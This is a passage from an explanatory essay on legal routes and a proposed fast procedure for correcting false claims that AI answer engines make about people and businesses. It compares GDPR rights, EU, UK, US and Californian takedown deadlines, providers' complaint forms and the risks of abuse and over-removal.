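ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court didn't consider whether OpenAI had broken the rules. The law firm expects the Irish regulator to take up those questions. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the Italian decision as the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe. Three years of proceedings therefore produced no ruling on how accurate a chatbot must be about people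 or how quickly a company must correct errors.

National regulators can still take urgent temporary measures, sometimes within days. Italy's original ban on ChatGPT in 2023 came ten days after the data breach that prompted it. An order to stop answering questions about one person would be a more proportionate response to a false claim than a ban on the whole service. A person can also sue the company under Article 79 without going to a regulator, usually in the country where they live.

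### Making a request

A request doesn't need a lawyer. One published template, *Request for rectification of personal data according to Art. 16 GDPR*, is a short letter. With it, a person can list the changes they want, ask the company to inform anyone who received the data, and extend the request to the company's other services. Extending the request is useful because a false claim can disappear from a chatbot's written answers but remain in its voice feature.

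For a chatbot, the owner of Tarn Hill should add the exact question, the full answer, the date and the product's name, along with the court notice that names the real defendant. The owner would also be wise to ask for erasure if correction proves impossible, and for the source of the claim, which could show whether there is a web page to correct. While the company checks the facts, Article 18 lets people who dispute the accuracy of their data demand that the company restrict how it uses that data, which for an answer engine could mean hiding the claim.

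OpenAI's form for removing personal data from ChatGPT's answers is one way to send such a request. Using a company's own form may keep the owner from being redirected, as the Munich publishers were. The owner should keep proof of the date, because the one-month limit runs from the day the company receives the request, regardless of the response time given on its form.

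## What would a fast and fair correction procedure need?

A good procedure would hide a disputed summary about Tarn Hill Solar within a day, then take longer to decide whether the claim is false. Existing laws set time limits for similar work, but none would guarantee the firm a corrected answer by a fixed date.

### Four legal deadlines

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives websites 48 hours to remove an intimate image published without the consent of the person shown. That person sends a signed request that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that it was published without their consent. The site must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the deadline on 19 May 2026, according to Techopedia's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Gives Platforms 48 Hours to Remove Deepfakes*. The removal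 rule covers AI-generated images but not text, so it wouldn't help Tarn Hill.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022), which covers illegal content of all kinds, sets no deadline in hours. A company that hosts other people's content has to confirm receipt of a notice and report its decision "without undue delay". The notice counts as giving the company knowledge only if a diligent company could recognize the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A message that said only "this is a lie" would probably fail that test. A court notice naming Tarn Hill Home Finance might pass, because a reviewer can spot the mix-up by comparing two names.

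It's unclear whether these hosting rules cover generated answers, since the Munich court treated an overview as Google's own statement. Under the Act, a notice should also give the content's exact location, such as a web address, which a generated answer may not have.

The United Kingdom has a more detailed timetable for complaints about users' posts. Under *The Defamation (Operators of Websites) Regulations 2013*, a website that wants to keep a particular defense against a libel claim has 48 hours to forward the complaint to the person who wrote the post, who then has five days to respond. If the writer doesn't respond, the website has another 48 hours to remove the post. Weekends and public holidays don't count toward the 48-hour periods. A complaint that arrives on a Monday morning could therefore lead to removal by midnight on Wednesday of the following week.

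If the writer of a post objects to its removal and supplies a name and postal address, the website can leave the post up without deciding who is right. This wouldn't work for an answer engine, because the operator's own system wrote the sentence and there is nobody to forward the complaint to. When a website can't contact the writer, the regulations require it to remove the post within 48 hours. If the same rule applied to answer engines, they would have to remove every statement that anyone complained about.

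California's *Civil Code section 48a* applies to news publishers. A person has 20 days after learning of a libel to demand a correction, and the publisher then has three weeks to print one about as conspicuous as the original. A publisher that does so owes only "special damages", which are financial losses the person can prove. Tarn Hill could still claim for canceled orders, but not for general harm to its reputation.

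The rule covers publications that carry news at least once a week, so an answer engine probably falls outside it. According to a June draft from the California Legislature (2015), the rule was also not meant for "casual postings" on social networks and forums.

| Rule | Time limit | What the company has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | 48 hours | Whether the request is valid |
| EU Digital Services Act | "Without undue delay" | Whether the content is illegal or breaks the company's own rules |
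| UK regulations | 48 hours, then 5 days for the writer, then 48 hours | Whether the complaint and the writer's response are complete |
| California section 48a | Three weeks | Whether to correct its own story |

Only the EU and California rules lead the company to consider whether an accusation is true, and neither demands an answer within days.

### Why a claim takes longer to judge than an image

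Software can match a known image without analyzing what it shows. OpenAI compares uploaded images with hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known child abuse images, and also uses a program to look for new abuse images. It removes anything suspicious until a person reviews it.

Text matching can't reliably identify the lawsuit claim, because its wording varies and the same sentence would be true about the lender. A reviewer has to look for evidence outside the answer, and it is harder to document that a lawsuit doesn't exist than that it does.

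An intimate image doesn't show whether the person consented to its publication, so Congress based removal on the person's signed statement instead of a long investigation. That's reasonable for intimate images, which the public rarely needs to see. If the same rule covered accusations, a company could get true reports of a lawsuit removed by signing a statement.

For many complaints, the operator can start with the easier question of whether the engine had any evidence for the sentence. A reviewer needs only minutes to read the pages the engine used. If none of them reports a lawsuit against Tarn Hill Solar, the operator can withdraw the sentence without investigating the firm.

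A source error takes longer because the reviewer would have to compare the blogger's post with the court notice and perhaps contact the attorney general's office. Some accusations, such as a customer's story about a pushy salesperson, may be impossible to settle in a week.

### A procedure for Tarn Hill

The times below are estimates for a clear case at a large operator that has already built the tools. They run from the day of the owner's report.

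| Step | What happens | Estimated completion |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The owner identifies the claim and sends evidence | Day 0 |
| Case number | The operator's system confirms receipt | Within minutes |
| Temporary block | The operator hides AI summaries for searches that name the firm | Day 1 |
| Decision | A reviewer checks the evidence | Day 3 |
| Diagnosis | An engineer finds the cause | Day 5 |
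| Lasting fix | The operator corrects whatever produced the claim | Day 7 |
| Repeated tests | The operator questions every product on ten dates | Day 17 |
| Closing message | The owner receives the results | Day 17 |
| Recheck | The operator tests each new model for the claim | Before each release |

The report should include the false sentence, the question that produced it, the date and the product. The UK regulations also require complainants to state the meaning they object to and say what is factually wrong. Tarn Hill's owner could write, "This means that a public authority has accused us of dishonest selling." Stating the meaning would help a reviewer recognize the claim in other wordings. Each generated answer could carry a reference number, which would replace the web address expected under the EU's rules.

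The case number connects later reports to the first one. If the claim returns in June, the reviewer can go straight to the diagnosis without deciding again whether the claim is false. The UK regulations have a similar shortcut, which requires removal within 48 hours when the same person reposts the same accusation and the complainant reports it for a third time. An answer engine's operator could apply the shortcut on the second report, since it has already decided that its own statement was false.

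If the owner has sent evidence, the temporary block should last until the decision, so that customers don't see the claim again during a slow review. Without evidence, the block could expire after three days.

To diagnose the error, the operator needs a log of the question, the retrieved text, the model version and whether the answer came from a cache. An engineer can then repeat the question without the blogger's post, and again with search turned off. If the false claim disappears when the post is removed, the post was probably the cause. If the claim still appears without search, the model's weights are probably contributing.

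The claim may also be missing from the engineer's test answers by chance. If it normally appears in a fifth of answers, 14 independent answers will all omit it about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴), so each version of the test needs at least 14 answers. The logs also contain people's private questions, so the operator should delete most logs quickly and keep only those connected to a complaint.

An operator could realistically make a lasting fix within seven days if it can send its own crawler to the corrected post and delete the stored answers. For the mix-up with the lender, or a claim stored in the model's weights, the operator could add a verified note, which would have to stay until a new model passed the same tests without it.

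The tests take ten days because one day without the false claim is weak evidence that it has been corrected. The operator can run them with the block off internally while still hiding the summary from the public. If the claim doesn't appear for several days, the operator could lift the public block and finish the tests.

In the closing message, the operator should tell the owner what caused the error, what it changed, how many answers it tested in each product, and how many of those contained the claim. According to Robby Starbuck, Meta told him only of "enhancements", which he had no way to check.

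Rechecking old cases at every release would take a lot of computing. If an operator asked 20 questions about each of 10,000 closed cases, three times each, it would have 600,000 answers to score. If the scoring software wrongly flagged 1% of them, people would have to read about 6,000 false alarms. Sixty answers per case also can't reliably detect a claim that appears less than 5% of the time. But this check would catch many of the worst recurrences, and an operator could test serious accusations more heavily, such as the life-sentence claim that James Keene says came back, according to Bot Mutiny.

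The whole procedure takes 17 days, compared with 25 in the earlier example, but the early block makes a bigger difference. Suppose two people a day read the false claim. In the 25-day example, it can stay visible for 18 days before the final week of checking, so up to 36 people read it. If a block starts after one day and stops nine in ten appearances, about three people read it before the lasting fix.

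The procedure would not reach people who had already read the claim. Under California law, a correction should be about as conspicuous as the libel, but an answer engine usually changes its answer without notice. The operator could notify signed-in users whose saved conversations contain the claim. It may be unable to reach people who searched without an account unless it also repeats the accusation to customers who never saw it.

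### What providers offer now

OpenAI has a form for reporting illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The company says it aims to respond "in a timely and proportionate manner", so Tarn Hill's owner wouldn't know when to expect a reply.

In a small test in September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used OpenAI's reporting form to report 20 harmful ChatGPT answers about self-harm and eating disorders. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the group received only one reply in two weeks. It came after seven days and didn't identify which report it was about.

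OpenAI may have acted on other reports without replying, and it may handle defamation complaints differently. Still, a company could avoid this failure by sending an automatic confirmation with a case number.

Other forms require more work from the complainant. OpenAI asks people who use its complaint form for Australia's Online Safety Act to explain in detail why content is illegal and to name the law if possible. It warns that it may not be able to act without enough information. Asking for evidence is fair, but the owner of a small firm may not know which law applies.

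OpenAI publishes the median time, in hours, that it takes to act on notices for services including ChatGPT and its search function, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. These medians are hard to interpret because, for a broad category, OpenAI takes the median of the subcategories' medians without weighting them by the number of reports. If a category had two subcategories, one with 1,000 notices and a median of 1 hour and the other with 3 notices and a median of 199 hours, the published figure would be 100 hours, although the median across all the notices would be about 1 hour.

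OpenAI also sorts notices by the reason the complainant selected, so a false accusation reported as a privacy problem would be counted as a privacy complaint. An operator could hide one answer within an hour while the same claim kept appearing in other answers for months.

Companies can count defamation complaints separately. Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, listed 18 defamation notices in its EU figures for the second half of 2025, or 17% of the total. OpenAI publishes detailed counts on other subjects, such as the 126,597 child exploitation reports it made in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. An answer engine's operator could publish the share of confirmed false claims that still appeared after 7, 30 and 90 days. That would be more useful than a median correction time, which can be short even if the slowest cases are never resolved.

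### Who would check the operator?

The EU will soon require more outside checks on ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classified it as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes it as the first generative AI service in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

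These duties include risk assessments, independent audits and data access for researchers. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to 6% of global revenue, and OpenAI says it is preparing to comply, as The Irish Times reported in *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

The duties may not cover every ChatGPT answer. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that ChatGPT doesn't always search the web. They argue that the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If regulators disagree, the strictest rules could cover the lawsuit claim only when ChatGPT searches the web, not when it answers from its weights.

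Researchers could use the new access to measure corrections. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using the Act's data access rules to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. A similar project could draw a random sample of closed complaints and repeat the questions to check whether fixes last, which an operator's own count of completed cases can't establish.

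Audits come too late to help an individual complainant. The Act also creates independent dispute bodies, which charge complainants little or nothing. They normally have 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex disputes, and their decisions aren't binding. Congress and the EU wrote their complaint rules mainly for user-generated content. The dispute bodies cover online platforms, so they may not be available for answers from a search engine. Extending them to answer engines would let Tarn Hill appeal without hiring a lawyer, but 90 days is too slow to replace the temporary block.

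### Could a dishonest company use the procedure to hide the truth?

Copyright complaints show how people could abuse a correction procedure. Someone who wants to remove a critical article can copy it onto a blog, give the copy an earlier date and claim that the original infringes it. US copyright law lets the accused publisher send a counter-notice and makes people liable for knowingly false claims. But a generated summary has no outside author who would notice its removal and object.

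The EU's right to be forgotten creates a related risk because it lets people ask a search engine to stop listing certain pages in searches for their names, even if the pages are accurate. The search engine decides first, weighing privacy against the public's interest in the information, and Google has refused many requests. A correction procedure should be narrower. If Tarn Hill Home Finance complains that its real lawsuit is embarrassing, the operator should reject the complaint.

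The EU's Act requires online platforms to temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently send obviously unfounded ones, after warning them. This wouldn't stop a company that files a single false complaint just before a sales campaign. Operators could deter that by allowing only one temporary block per claim and requiring a signed statement. They could also publish companies' requests after deciding them, so that a journalist could see that the lender had tried to hide its lawsuit. Private individuals would need more confidentiality, because publishing their requests would spread the accusations against them.

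Even honest complaints can lead companies to remove too much. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". The Act's incentives support at least part of this criticism, because a site risks a penalty if it misses the removal deadline but is protected if it removes a lawful image in good faith.

Suppose leaving a false claim visible costs an operator F, hiding a true one costs it H, and p is the chance that the complaint is right. The operator saves money by hiding the claim whenever:

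p > H/(F + H)

If F is $99,000 and H is $1,000, it should hide anything with more than a 1% chance of being false. A law that only increases F would make this worse. In *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, Manic (2026) expects liability to have this effect, making cautious answer engines stop naming businesses when the facts about them are ambiguous.

Lawmakers could lower F by protecting operators that complete each step on time, much as the UK regulations protect websites. They could raise H by letting anyone with evidence appeal a wrongful removal, and by requiring operators to publish how many removals they reversed. The temporary block would still hide some true statements, but only in the AI summary and for a few days.

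Smaller operators couldn't easily meet these standards. The EU exempts small companies from transparency reporting and from most of its rules for online platforms, but they still have to accept notices if they host content. A similar division would suit answer engines. A five-person company that builds a product on OpenAI's model could confirm complaints and hide answers, then forward the case to OpenAI if the error seemed to come from the model's weights.

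Complainants may need help as well. The EU gives priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", independent organizations with recognized expertise. A consumer group or fact-checking organization could file such notices about false claims in AI answers and collect the evidence that a small firm can't.

Operators of answer engines should have to check the accusations their systems publish, as newspapers do. The hardest objection is that private companies shouldn't decide what is true, but requiring an operator to have evidence for a sentence gives it less power than letting it settle the underlying dispute. When good sources disagree about whether a company cheated its customers, the engine can link to sources on both sides and leave the question to a court.
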